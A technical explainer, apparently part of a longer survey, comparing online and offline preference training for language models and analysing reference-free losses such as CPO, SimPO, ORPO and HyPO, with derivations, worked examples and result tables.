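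A fair comparison also has to account for how far each policy has moved from its starting point, since longer training or weaker regularisation moves it further. The researchers therefore plotted each checkpoint's win rate, as judged by the golden model, against its KL divergence from the SFT policy. They tried a range of learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths for the offline policies. For the online policies they used only one setting, which earlier work had tuned for summarisation.

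Win rates rose and then fell in both groups, the usual pattern of overoptimisation. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally did better, and they peaked higher on all four tasks. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Online training can therefore do better even when it adds no new preference information, so the annotator can't fully explain its advantage.

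### More varied data, better data, or better timing?

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training wins because it covers more responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained an offline policy on them. Without shuffling, this would just repeat the online run. The shuffled dataset has the same responses and labels as the online run, so only the timing differs. Training on it worked little better than training on the ordinary offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. Light shuffling did no harm. The pairs can therefore be slightly old, as long as they arrive while the policy is still likely to write something similar.

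Higher-quality responses did not close the gap between offline and online training either. The researchers sampled new pairs from the finished online policy, which wrote much better responses than the SFT policy, and had the golden model label them. An offline policy trained on these pairs barely improved on its starting point. In theory it should have ended up better than the policy that wrote the data, but the theory assumes that the data could contain any response. Real samples from a strong policy cover only a small part of that space.

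Data close to the starting policy did help. Pairs with one response from the SFT policy and one from an online checkpoint at step 800 worked better than pairs from the checkpoints at steps 800 and 4,000. A larger quality difference within each pair was not enough on its own. The original dataset was also hard to beat, probably because the SFT stage had already trained the policy on both responses of every pair. This makes the offline baseline here stronger than one that uses another model's outputs.

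### Better at telling responses apart, worse at writing them

DPO and IPO train the policy to classify which of two responses is preferred. The policy's prediction is the response whose log-probability has risen more relative to the reference model. The separate proxy model classified the training pairs more accurately than a policy of the same size, with 70% to 90% accuracy compared with a peak of about 70% for the offline policies. Online training therefore learns from a more accurate classifier built from the same data, which may explain part of its advantage.

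However, Tang and colleagues found little correlation between classification accuracy and response quality among the offline policies. The online policies classified the dataset's pairs at or below chance but still produced better responses than the offline ones.

Fresh samples probably help most by letting the judge correct the policy when it shifts probability to bad responses, although the experiments do not isolate this effect. In every run, the dataset's preferred responses became less likely during training, as the loss permits, and the drop was steepest offline. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and a fixed dataset has no labels for those. If an online policy shifts probability to a bad response, it will soon sample that response and the judge can mark it down.

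Results with a simpler loss support this reading. Online training with "Best-of-2", which ignores the rejected response and fine-tunes on the preferred one, still beat ordinary offline training on two of the three tasks, with little difference on Chatbot Arena. But this time the shuffled online data worked about as well as the online run. Timing seems to matter most when the loss lowers the probability of some responses, whereas for plain imitation it is enough for the dataset to contain the right responses.

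The gap narrowed but did not close as policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Shuffled online data came much closer to true online training on two of three tasks, while the ordinary offline dataset caught up more slowly. Timing may therefore matter less for large models, but these were all T5 models, well short of the state of the art even in 2024.

### How each update can make the next batch more informative

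Kim and colleagues explain mathematically why on-policy training helps, using a narrower idea of coverage. Here, coverage means how well samples from the current policy reveal the differences that matter for the target policy, which is the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective.

Suppose, as an invented example, that responses differ only in whether they cite a source. The current policy cites one 1% of the time, and the target policy would do so 50% of the time. If we sample pairs of responses from the current policy, only about 2% of pairs will contain one response that cites a source and one that doesn't, and only those pairs can show whether citing is better. If the first update raises the citation rate to 20%, then 32% of pairs sampled from the updated policy will be informative, so a batch of the same size will have about 16 times as many useful comparisons.

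For the general case, let $\phi(x,y)$ be a vector of features of a response and $V(\pi)$ the covariance of those features under policy $\pi$, averaged over prompts. The coverage of the target $\pi^*$ by $\pi$ is

$$C_{\pi\to\pi^*}=\inf\{C>0 : V(\pi^*)\preceq C\,V(\pi)\}$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the inequality holds for the variance in every direction. A smaller coverage value is better. The example has one feature, with variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the citation rate. Coverage falls from about 25 at the start (0.25 divided by 0.0099) to about 1.6 after the update (0.25 divided by 0.16).

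Now let $r_k$ bound the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. With $n$ new pairs per round, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound in the paper has the form

$$r_{k+1}^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

If the batch size $n$ is large enough for the first update to bring the policy closer to the target, the next batch has better coverage, so the same number of pairs gives a smaller error. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches the limit set by the batch size. A learner that samples only from the initial policy keeps the poor coverage it started with.

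The total number of pairs needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is then roughly

$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

where $R$ is the largest starting distance that the analysis allows. With $C(R)=10{,}000$, $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the offline figure is a million and the on-policy figure about 46,000. The offline learner pays for poor coverage and high precision multiplied together, and the on-policy learner pays for them more or less separately. Both still need about $C(R)$ pairs before they can learn anything useful. Fresh sampling is no shortcut for a policy that almost never produces the kind of response it needs to learn about.

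These results rest on strong assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards, and the annotator's labels must follow the true preference probabilities. The policy must be the starting model reweighted by a linear function of fixed features, and the target policy must belong to the same family. The target policy's responses must vary in every feature direction, and each round of training must reach the exact minimum of the DPO loss. The offline bound is also a worst case, with a starting policy chosen to be difficult.

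The theory doesn't really explain the results of Tang and colleagues. Its on-policy learner gets a new, trustworthy label for every fresh pair, whereas their online policies had only labels from a proxy trained on the old data. The theory also can't explain why shuffling did damage, because the order of the pairs within a dataset has no effect if each update finds the exact minimum of the loss. It better explains why several rounds with a good annotator beat one round.

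Kim and colleagues also describe a hybrid method that draws half of its samples from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, designed in advance to vary along every feature. In theory, this method needs only two rounds, however poor the initial coverage. But computing the fixed distribution requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, so the method is far from practical use.

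The experiments used the same reward model to label both fresh and offline data. On TL;DR summaries, the on-policy version of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy trained for five rounds on fresh samples, while the offline version made five passes over the samples from round one. The on-policy version did much better over five repeated runs, and the offline version stopped improving early and then got worse. However, the on-policy version saw five times as many labelled pairs, so part of its advantage may come from more data.

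On general chat, the starting model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) had a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%. On-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its first, second and third rounds. One on-policy round therefore did slightly worse than three off-policy passes, while three rounds did about four points better. That gain is useful, but much smaller than the theory's worst case might suggest.

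### When an existing dataset works better

Fresh samples can also do worse. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds each, using either pairs from the public UltraFeedback dataset or pairs sampled from the model being trained. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both sets of pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

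| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Dataset | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Fresh | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Dataset, then fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Fresh, then dataset | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from fresh pairs as from the dataset, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from fresh pairs as from the dataset. But once Zephyr had trained on the dataset, a second round on fresh pairs added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on the dataset. Zephyr did best when it trained on the dataset first and then on fresh pairs, finishing 14 points higher than it did after two rounds of fresh pairs. Phi-2's results point the opposite way from Llama-3's, but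 its win rates are so low that differences of a point or two could be chance.

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training, "preference injection" and "preference fine-tuning". In the first, the model rarely writes good responses, so its own samples contain little worth reinforcing and it needs varied examples. In the second, it writes reasonably well and benefits more from high-quality examples, which its own samples can now provide.

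They tested the idea by training Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3, which were better on average than the dataset's but less varied. In the first round, training on these responses added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the dataset. After a first round on the dataset, Llama-3's responses added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more of the same dataset. The better source changed between rounds, as the theory suggests, even though neither was on-policy. Zephyr's own fresh samples still did best in the second round, adding 12.5 points, although their lead over Llama-3's responses disappears in the raw win rates.

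One way to choose between an existing dataset and fresh samples is to compare them before training. For each prompt, a preference model compares each of two responses from the model being trained with each of two from the dataset, which gives four match-ups. If the dataset wins more than half of all match-ups, the rule is to train on the dataset, and otherwise on fresh samples. At the start, Llama-3 won 62% of its match-ups, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. After a round of training on the dataset, Zephyr won 66%. In effect, the test checks whether the model already writes better responses than those in the dataset, which is worth knowing even if one doubts that training has two distinct stages.

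The test was clearly wrong for one of these nine starting points, Zephyr after a round on fresh pairs. It won 58% of match-ups, yet the dataset still helped it more than fresh pairs did (8.5 points against 5.5). Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's samples, which won only 46% of comparisons after a correction for length. If so, the preference model's bias towards long answers can make the test unreliable. Two further models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, scored below 50% throughout and did better with the dataset, as expected. The pattern was broadly the same with the SLiC loss, except that Llama-3 fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when it switched from the dataset to fresh pairs, a switch that had worked well with DPO.

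These results are in some tension with those of Tang and colleagues, who found that good responses from a distant policy hardly helped. One possible reason is that their SFT stage had already trained the policy on the dataset's responses, so it had far less to learn from outside examples than Zephyr did.

### A strong teacher can replace fresh samples

The benefit is also limited when the annotator could write good responses itself. Sharma and colleagues' main finding was that AI feedback helps mostly when the annotator is stronger than the teacher that wrote the fine-tuning data, and they offer two possible explanations.

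One limit of training on fresh outputs is that a weak policy gives the annotator no good responses to choose from. One simulation used 100 possible responses ranked by true quality, with the teacher's responses centred on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Each method had 500,000 training examples. Learning from preferences between its own samples improved the student, but it stayed well below a student that had just imitated the teacher. The preferences could only reinforce responses that the student already produced. If its samples had included some above the 80th percentile, preference training could have overtaken imitation.

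The other explanation concerns the model itself. The researchers trained each of two base models on preference pairs sampled for the other. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval against an older OpenAI model, with standard errors of about 1.7 points.

| Model in training | Pairs sampled with Llama 7B | Pairs sampled with Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

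Mistral scored less than three points lower when trained on Llama's samples than on its own, and Llama did no worse with Mistral's. The choice of base model affected scores far more than whether the model trained on its own samples. The experiment's design weakens these results as evidence against the importance of on-policy data. Every pair contained one response from the teacher and only one from the policy, which worked better than using two policy samples. Both base models had also been fine-tuned on GPT-3.5 responses, which probably made their samples more alike.

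### When both samples are alike

Online DPO learns from differences between two samples, so it stops learning when the policy always writes the same thing. The gradient of the loss is proportional to

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

This is zero for identical responses. If two responses share their first 50 tokens and then diverge, the contribution of those tokens cancels exactly. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case of a fully deterministic policy, where another round of sampling adds nothing to the coverage of the data, however good the annotator is.

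The same difficulty appears in a milder form in mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues built each pair from one correct and one incorrect solution, so they skipped problems whose samples were all correct or all incorrect, which excluded roughly half of each batch. The policy's next-token distributions also became much less varied during online and semi-online training on mathematics, and adding a loss term that rewards variety did not reliably fix this. The effect was weaker for chat, where a reward model's graded scores could nearly always rank one response above another.

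An exploration bonus tries to keep the samples varied. The method from Bai and colleagues, COPO, adds a term to the DPO objective that favours responses unlike those already in the data:

$$\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right]$$

Here $N(x,y)$ is the number of times the prompt and response have occurred together, and $\alpha$ scales the bonus. With $\lambda=1$, a new response earns a bonus of 1, a response seen three times earns 0.5, and one seen 99 times earns 0.1. Long responses almost never recur word for word, so a small added network estimates a "pseudo-count" from the model's internal representation of the text. For rewards that are linear in known features, the researchers proved that the total shortfall from the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per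 round goes to zero. They also report better instruction-following with Zephyr and Llama-3.

Kim and colleagues argue that on-policy sampling improves coverage without such a bonus. The two positions are compatible, because their result requires a first batch large enough to overcome the initial coverage problem, and in the worst case the required size grows exponentially with the distance to the target. A bonus is most useful when good responses are so rare that ordinary sampling would need an impractical number of attempts to find them. Without one, online preference training mainly reshapes what the model can already do, according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026).

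### How often to refresh, and what it costs

Since slightly old samples do little harm, a trainer can save effort by refreshing them less often. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying the refresh interval $s$. They also compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes each one more or less likely depending on whether its reward is above or below the group average.

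| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 (GPT-4 judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | not reported | not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
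| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

For mathematics, refreshing the samples every 100 updates ($s=100$) worked as well as refreshing them at every update. For chat, $s=100$ was too unstable to use, perhaps because the training set had only 1,000 prompts and the policy went through all of them in 32 updates. Refreshing every 5 or 10 updates came close to fully online training on most measures. On Arena-Hard, $s=10$ was seven points behind fully online training with GPT-4o as judge, but about level with it when an older GPT-4 was the judge. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly overall, and each was ahead on some tests. These results come from a single starting model, so the right interval for another model could be quite different.

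Advice differs on whether to update the reference model during training. On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses could become extremely short, with lower reward, unless they updated the reference model along with the generator. Kim and colleagues advise against replacing it with the latest policy, because the effect of the reward would then accumulate over rounds. After $K$ rounds the policy would be proportional to $\pi_0\exp(Kr/\beta)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and it would eventually produce only the highest-scoring response. They saw a mild version of this with REBEL, a related method that updates its reference. Its AlpacaEval win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. For a mathematics problem with one correct answer, concentrating on the highest-scoring response may be harmless or even desirable, which could explain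 the different advice.

DPO seems to tolerate stale samples better than GRPO. Its loss can use pairs from any source, whereas GRPO estimates a gradient for the current policy and needs corrections when the samples come from an older one. In *GAC* (2026), standard GRPO got steadily worse as the delay between sampling and training grew, and it collapsed at a delay of 32 updates. At a delay of 16, existing corrections left Qwen3-8B four to five points below the 53.8% it scored without delay, while the paper's own correction reached 53.7%. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also recovers the lost accuracy with a modified version of GRPO. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a large study, found that a maximum delay of 8 worked best in its set-up.

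Delays are useful despite these problems because they keep the hardware busy. A semi-online trainer, for instance, can generate the responses for the next $s$ updates in parallel. *Performance Foundations of Parallel &amp; Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) recommends monitoring the age of the samples and their divergence from the current policy to detect when the delay has become too long. DPO trains on two responses per prompt, usually fewer than GRPO, so each update takes less memory.

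Annotation adds a separate cost. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, but Sharma and colleagues point out that the opposite can be true for a language model, which has to read both answers in full before judging them. Asking the strong model for one good response may then cost less than asking it for a preference.

For agents that carry out long research tasks, each sample can involve many steps, so some developers avoid repeated generation. The agent in *OffSeeker* (2026) was trained with offline DPO on about 21,000 pairs. Its developers sampled several attempts at each task from the fine-tuned model and paired the two best with the two worst. For ordinary text, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a compromise that takes less compute than repeated generation. Developers generate one batch from the model before training and mix it with an existing dataset.

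## What changes in the loss when the reference model is removed?

Unlike fresh sampling, removing the reference model changes the DPO loss. The change is limited because DPO uses the reference model for only one number per pair. Methods without a reference model differ in what they replace that number with and in what else they add to keep training stable.

### The reference margin as an offset

In the DPO loss for a single pair, $\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}}))$, the reference margin $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a constant that the policy margin $m_\theta$ has to exceed before the loss drops below $\log 2$. Two reference models with the same margins on a dataset lead to the same training run, even if one assigns far higher probabilities to all the outputs.

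The offset appears in the gradient only in the weight, $\sigma(-\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}}))$, so it changes how far a pair moves the parameters but not in which direction.

At the first step of ordinary DPO, the policy's margin and the reference model's margin cancel, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. Without the reference margin, the weights differ from the start. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair on which the starting model has a margin of −9 gets a weight of 0.71, and a pair with a margin of +9 gets 0.29. Removing the reference model therefore shifts early training towards the pairs that the starting model orders wrongly.

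### CPO: no offset, plus a fine-tuning term

Xu and colleagues remove the offset by replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every output the same probability. The reference margin is then zero for every pair:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta;U)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,m_\theta)\big]$$

This $U$ has to be uniform over whole outputs. A model that picked each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would not meet this condition, because each extra token would lower an output's log-probability by 10.4. If the preferred output were eight tokens longer than the rejected one, the reference margin would be −83.

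CPO then adds an NLL term on the preferred output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,m_\theta)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The NLL term comes from a constraint on the KL divergence between $\pi_w$, an ideal policy that exactly reproduces the preferred data, and the trained policy. Xu and colleagues require this divergence to stay small, and move the requirement into the loss with a multiplier of 1. They also assume that $\pi_w$ gives each preferred translation a probability of 1, which reduces the divergence to $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, the ordinary SFT loss. CPO therefore anchors the trained policy to the preferred outputs instead of the starting model.

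With $w=\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\ell_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-(1+\beta w)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\beta w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the setting Xu and colleagues used, $\beta w$ is always below 0.1, so the NLL term pulls the preferred output up more than ten times as strongly as the preference term does. As written, the formula amounts to supervised fine-tuning with a mild push away from the rejected output. But if the trainer's code averages the NLL term over tokens instead of summing it, the pull on each token of a 20-token output falls from 1 to 0.05, which is about level with the preference term.

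The NLL term also counters a weakness of DPO, which can let the log-probabilities of both translations fall, by always pushing to raise that of the preferred one. The term can be used with a reference model too. When Xu and colleagues added it to ordinary DPO, they came close to CPO's translation scores, so it probably explains more of CPO's advantage over DPO than the missing reference model does.

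### What CPO's Theorem 1 proves

Xu and colleagues justify the zero offset with a theorem. If the reference model is the ideal policy $\pi_w$, then

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta;\pi_w)+C\;\le\;\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta;U),\qquad C=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_w(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Minimising the loss without a reference model would then also push down the DPO loss, up to a constant.

The proof, in their Appendix C, is short. It sets $\pi_w(y_w\mid x)=1$ for every pair, so that this term disappears from the DPO loss, and expands the sigmoid:

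$$\ell=-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_w(y_l\mid x)+\log\!\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)^\beta\,\pi_w(y_l\mid x)^\beta+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)^\beta\big)$$

The second term does not depend on the policy, so adding $C$ cancels it. In the last term, $\pi_w(y_l\mid x)^\beta$ is at most 1, and replacing it with 1 can only make the loss larger. The result is the loss with the uniform reference.

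The problem is in the first step. Probabilities add up to one, so if $\pi_w$ gives the preferred output a probability of 1, it gives the rejected output a probability of 0. Then $C$ is minus infinity and the DPO loss is infinite. One can make sense of the statement by treating it as a limit, but in that limit the DPO weight is 1 for every pair, whereas in ordinary DPO the weight depends on how well the policy does.

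A more useful version needs no ideal policy. Write $\ell_{\mathrm{free}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta)$ for the preference loss without a reference model. Both losses are values of the same function, $f(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, with $\ell_{\mathrm{free}}=f(\beta m_\theta)$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=f(\beta m_\theta-\beta m_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The slope of $f$ is always between −1 and 0, so lowering its argument by some amount raises its value by at least nothing and at most that amount. If the reference margin is not negative, this gives

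$$\ell_{\mathrm{free}}\;\le\;\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}\;\le\;\ell_{\mathrm{free}}+\beta\,m_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

The right-hand inequality is Theorem 1 for a single pair, since the reference margin is $-\log\pi_w(y_l\mid x)$ when $\pi_w(y_w\mid x)=1$. If the reference margin is negative, the same argument gives $\ell_{\mathrm{free}}-\beta|m_{\mathrm{ref}}|\le\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}\le\ell_{\mathrm{free}}$. Lowering the reference-free loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss for any reference model.

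The upper bound on the DPO loss is a fairly weak justification for removing the reference model, because it can be far above the reference-free loss. With a reference margin of 50, a policy margin of 10 and $\beta=0.1$, the reference-free loss is 0.31, the upper bound is 5.31 and the DPO loss is 4.02. DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.98, while the reference-free loss gives it 0.27. The two losses are close when the reference margin is small. With a reference margin of 2 and the same $\beta$, they differ by at most 0.2. But the bound only limits the difference in their values, and two losses with similar values can still have different minima.

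The theorem also gives the wrong approximation for comparing CPO with ordinary DPO, because it uses an ideal policy as the reference model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the usual reference is the starting checkpoint. Setting the offset to zero weakens the gradient on every pair if the reference is an ideal policy, whose margins are all positive, but strengthens it on the many pairs where the starting checkpoint has a negative margin.

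### SimPO: averages and a constant margin

SimPO replaces the summed log-probability of an output with the average per token. Write $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the averages of the preferred and rejected outputs, where $a=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The loss and its weight are

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big),\qquad s=\sigma\big(\gamma-\beta(a_w-a_l)\big)$$

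and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\ell_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\beta s\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ acts as an offset that is the same for every pair. At $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, which Meng and colleagues used for one of their Llama 3 models, the weight falls below 0.5 only when the preferred output's average log-probability per token is more than 0.5 higher than the rejected output's. At that threshold, a typical token in the preferred output is about 1.65 times as probable as one in the rejected output. The values of $\beta$ are much larger than in DPO because average log-probabilities are much smaller in magnitude than summed ones.

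Averaging log-probabilities over tokens removes the length bias that comes from summing them. Each extra token lowers the sum, so when the preferred output is longer, a loss on sums keeps raising its probability to compensate. When the preferred output is shorter, its sum is usually higher already, and the policy learns little from the pair. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the length of a held-out response and its average log-probability after training. It was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

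In DPO, the log-probabilities under the reference model also fall with length, so subtracting them removes part of the length effect. A method that drops the reference model loses this correction. SimPO compensates by averaging log-probabilities over tokens, but CPO has no replacement. Averaging can also be combined with a reference model. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of the training library TRL, describes a version of DPO that keeps the reference model and normalises by length.

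SimPO's loss has no NLL term or any other term that keeps the policy close to its starting model. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small anyway, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models. They add that in principle a policy could reach a low SimPO loss and still degenerate. Software developers seem to take this risk seriously. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes SimPO as a setting of the CPO trainer with the NLL weight at zero, and also describes a combination of the two methods for stability. Swift, another training library, adds the NLL term to SimPO by default.

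### ORPO: fine-tuning with a penalty

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines SFT and preference training in a single stage, so it has no earlier fine-tuned checkpoint to use as a reference model. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) motivate the method with an experiment in which they fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset. The rejected responses became more probable too, at times more so than the preferred ones, because SFT teaches the general style of the data, which both kinds of response share.

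They therefore add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. Let $P=e^{a}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and let the odds be $P/(1-P)$. For one pair,

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-a_w+\lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{OR}},\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{OR}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

Averaging is essential. Hong and colleagues describe the odds as how much likelier the model is to generate an output than not to, but that would require the probability of the whole output, which is so close to zero that the odds are practically equal to it. An odds ratio would then add nothing to a ratio of probabilities.

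The gradient of the penalty is

$$\nabla_\theta\ell_{\mathrm{OR}}=-\delta\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta a_w}{1-P_w}-\frac{\nabla_\theta a_l}{1-P_l}\right),\qquad \delta=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{odds}(y_w)/\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}$$

The weight $\delta$ plays the same role as the sigmoid weight in the other losses. The paper's formula leaves out the minus sign. The factor $1/(1-P)$ rises from 1.1 at $P=0.1$ to 10 at $P=0.9$, so it amplifies the gradient when $P$ is high, not when $P$ is low as Hong and colleagues write.

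They prefer odds to plain probabilities because the log odds ratio covers a wider range for the same pair of probabilities. The model can then reach a small loss without suppressing the rejected response very hard, which they consider risky while it is still learning the domain. The penalty is also light, since they set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models.

### One pair under four losses

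An invented example shows how much the losses can differ on the same pair. The policy assigns a log-probability of −30 to the preferred output, which has 20 tokens, and −24 to the rejected output, which has 12. The policy margin is −6 and the reference margin is −9.

For DPO with $\beta=0.1$, the policy's log-probability margin is 3 above the offset, so the weight is $\sigma(-0.3)\approx0.43$. For CPO, the offset is zero and the weight is $\sigma(0.6)\approx0.65$. For SimPO, the average log-probabilities per token are −1.5 and −2.0, so with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ the weight is $\sigma(1-2\times0.5)=0.5$.

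These weights are not directly comparable, because each loss also multiplies by its own $\beta$ and SimPO divides by length. The last two columns of the table include these factors and give the push on each token's log-probability.

| Loss | Lead of the preferred output | Offset | Weight | Push up, per preferred token | Push down, per rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −6 | −9 | 0.43 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
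| CPO | −6 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.065, plus 1 from the NLL term | 0.065 |
| SimPO | +0.5 per token | 0.5 per token | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| ORPO ($\lambda=0.1$) | +0.61 (log odds ratio) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.002, plus 0.05 from fine-tuning | 0.003 |

DPO gives the pair a below-average weight because the policy has already improved on the reference model. CPO uses only the policy's probabilities, and the policy still makes the rejected output about 400 times as probable as the preferred one, so CPO gives the pair a larger weight.

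SimPO reverses the order of the two outputs because the preferred output has the higher average log-probability per token. Its summed log-probability is lower only because it is eight tokens longer. Its per-token lead of 0.5 exactly matches the lead that $\gamma$ requires, so the pair's weight is 0.5; without $\gamma$ it would be 0.27. Whether the policy ranks this pair correctly therefore depends on whether the loss sums or averages log-probabilities, not on the reference model.

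### Premature satisfaction and HyPO

The DPO weight in the example is open to criticism because it has already begun to fall while the policy still gives the rejected output the higher probability. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. It occurs on what they call "pessimistic" pairs, where the reference margin is negative. In their own example, with $\beta=1$, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, the DPO weight is 0.12, against 0.73 without the reference model.

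The underlying objection is that training rewards the policy for improving on the reference model, while generation depends only on the policy's own probabilities. Meng and colleagues had measured this mismatch earlier and found that, in almost half of the training pairs a DPO-trained policy ranked correctly relative to its reference model, the policy still gave the preferred output a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

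A better reference model helps only partly. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins on UltraFeedback for several versions of Llama-3-8B. Even with a version already trained with SimPO, about 45% of the pairs remained pessimistic.

Their fix, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, was published at the ICLR 2026 conference and changes one line of code. It clips the offset at zero:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-\max\{0,\,m_{\mathrm{ref}}\})\big)$$

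HyPO is ordinary DPO when the reference margin is positive or zero. When the margin is negative, HyPO uses the reference-free loss, which raises the weight in the example above from 0.43 to 0.65. A larger offset always means a larger weight, so HyPO gives each pair the larger of the DPO weight and the reference-free weight. Yuan and colleagues present HyPO as keeping DPO's stability where the reference model is reliable. That is true of the loss on those pairs, but HyPO never gives a pair less weight than DPO does, so it probably moves the policy further from its starting point overall.

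With otherwise identical settings, the policy gave the preferred output the higher probability on 60.4% of evaluation pairs when trained with HyPO, compared with 55.9% when trained with DPO. So HyPO's clip helps, though the policy still ranks about two pairs in five in the wrong order. The paper's main results also rely on a SimPO-trained reference model and a constant extra margin of 10. The clip alone gives about half of the full recipe's average gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0.

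It is not obvious that DPO is making a mistake on pessimistic pairs. Under the KL-regularised objective, the best policy has a margin of

$$m^*=m_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If judges would choose the preferred output 60% of the time, the difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model is 0.41. With a reference margin of −9 and $\beta=0.1$, the best margin is then about −5, still negative. It becomes positive only if judges would choose the preferred output more than 71% of the time. Anyone who wants the KL penalty should therefore expect some pairs to stay in the "wrong" order. The objection is stronger when the labels are clear-cut, or when the starting model is so weak that there is little reason to stay near it.

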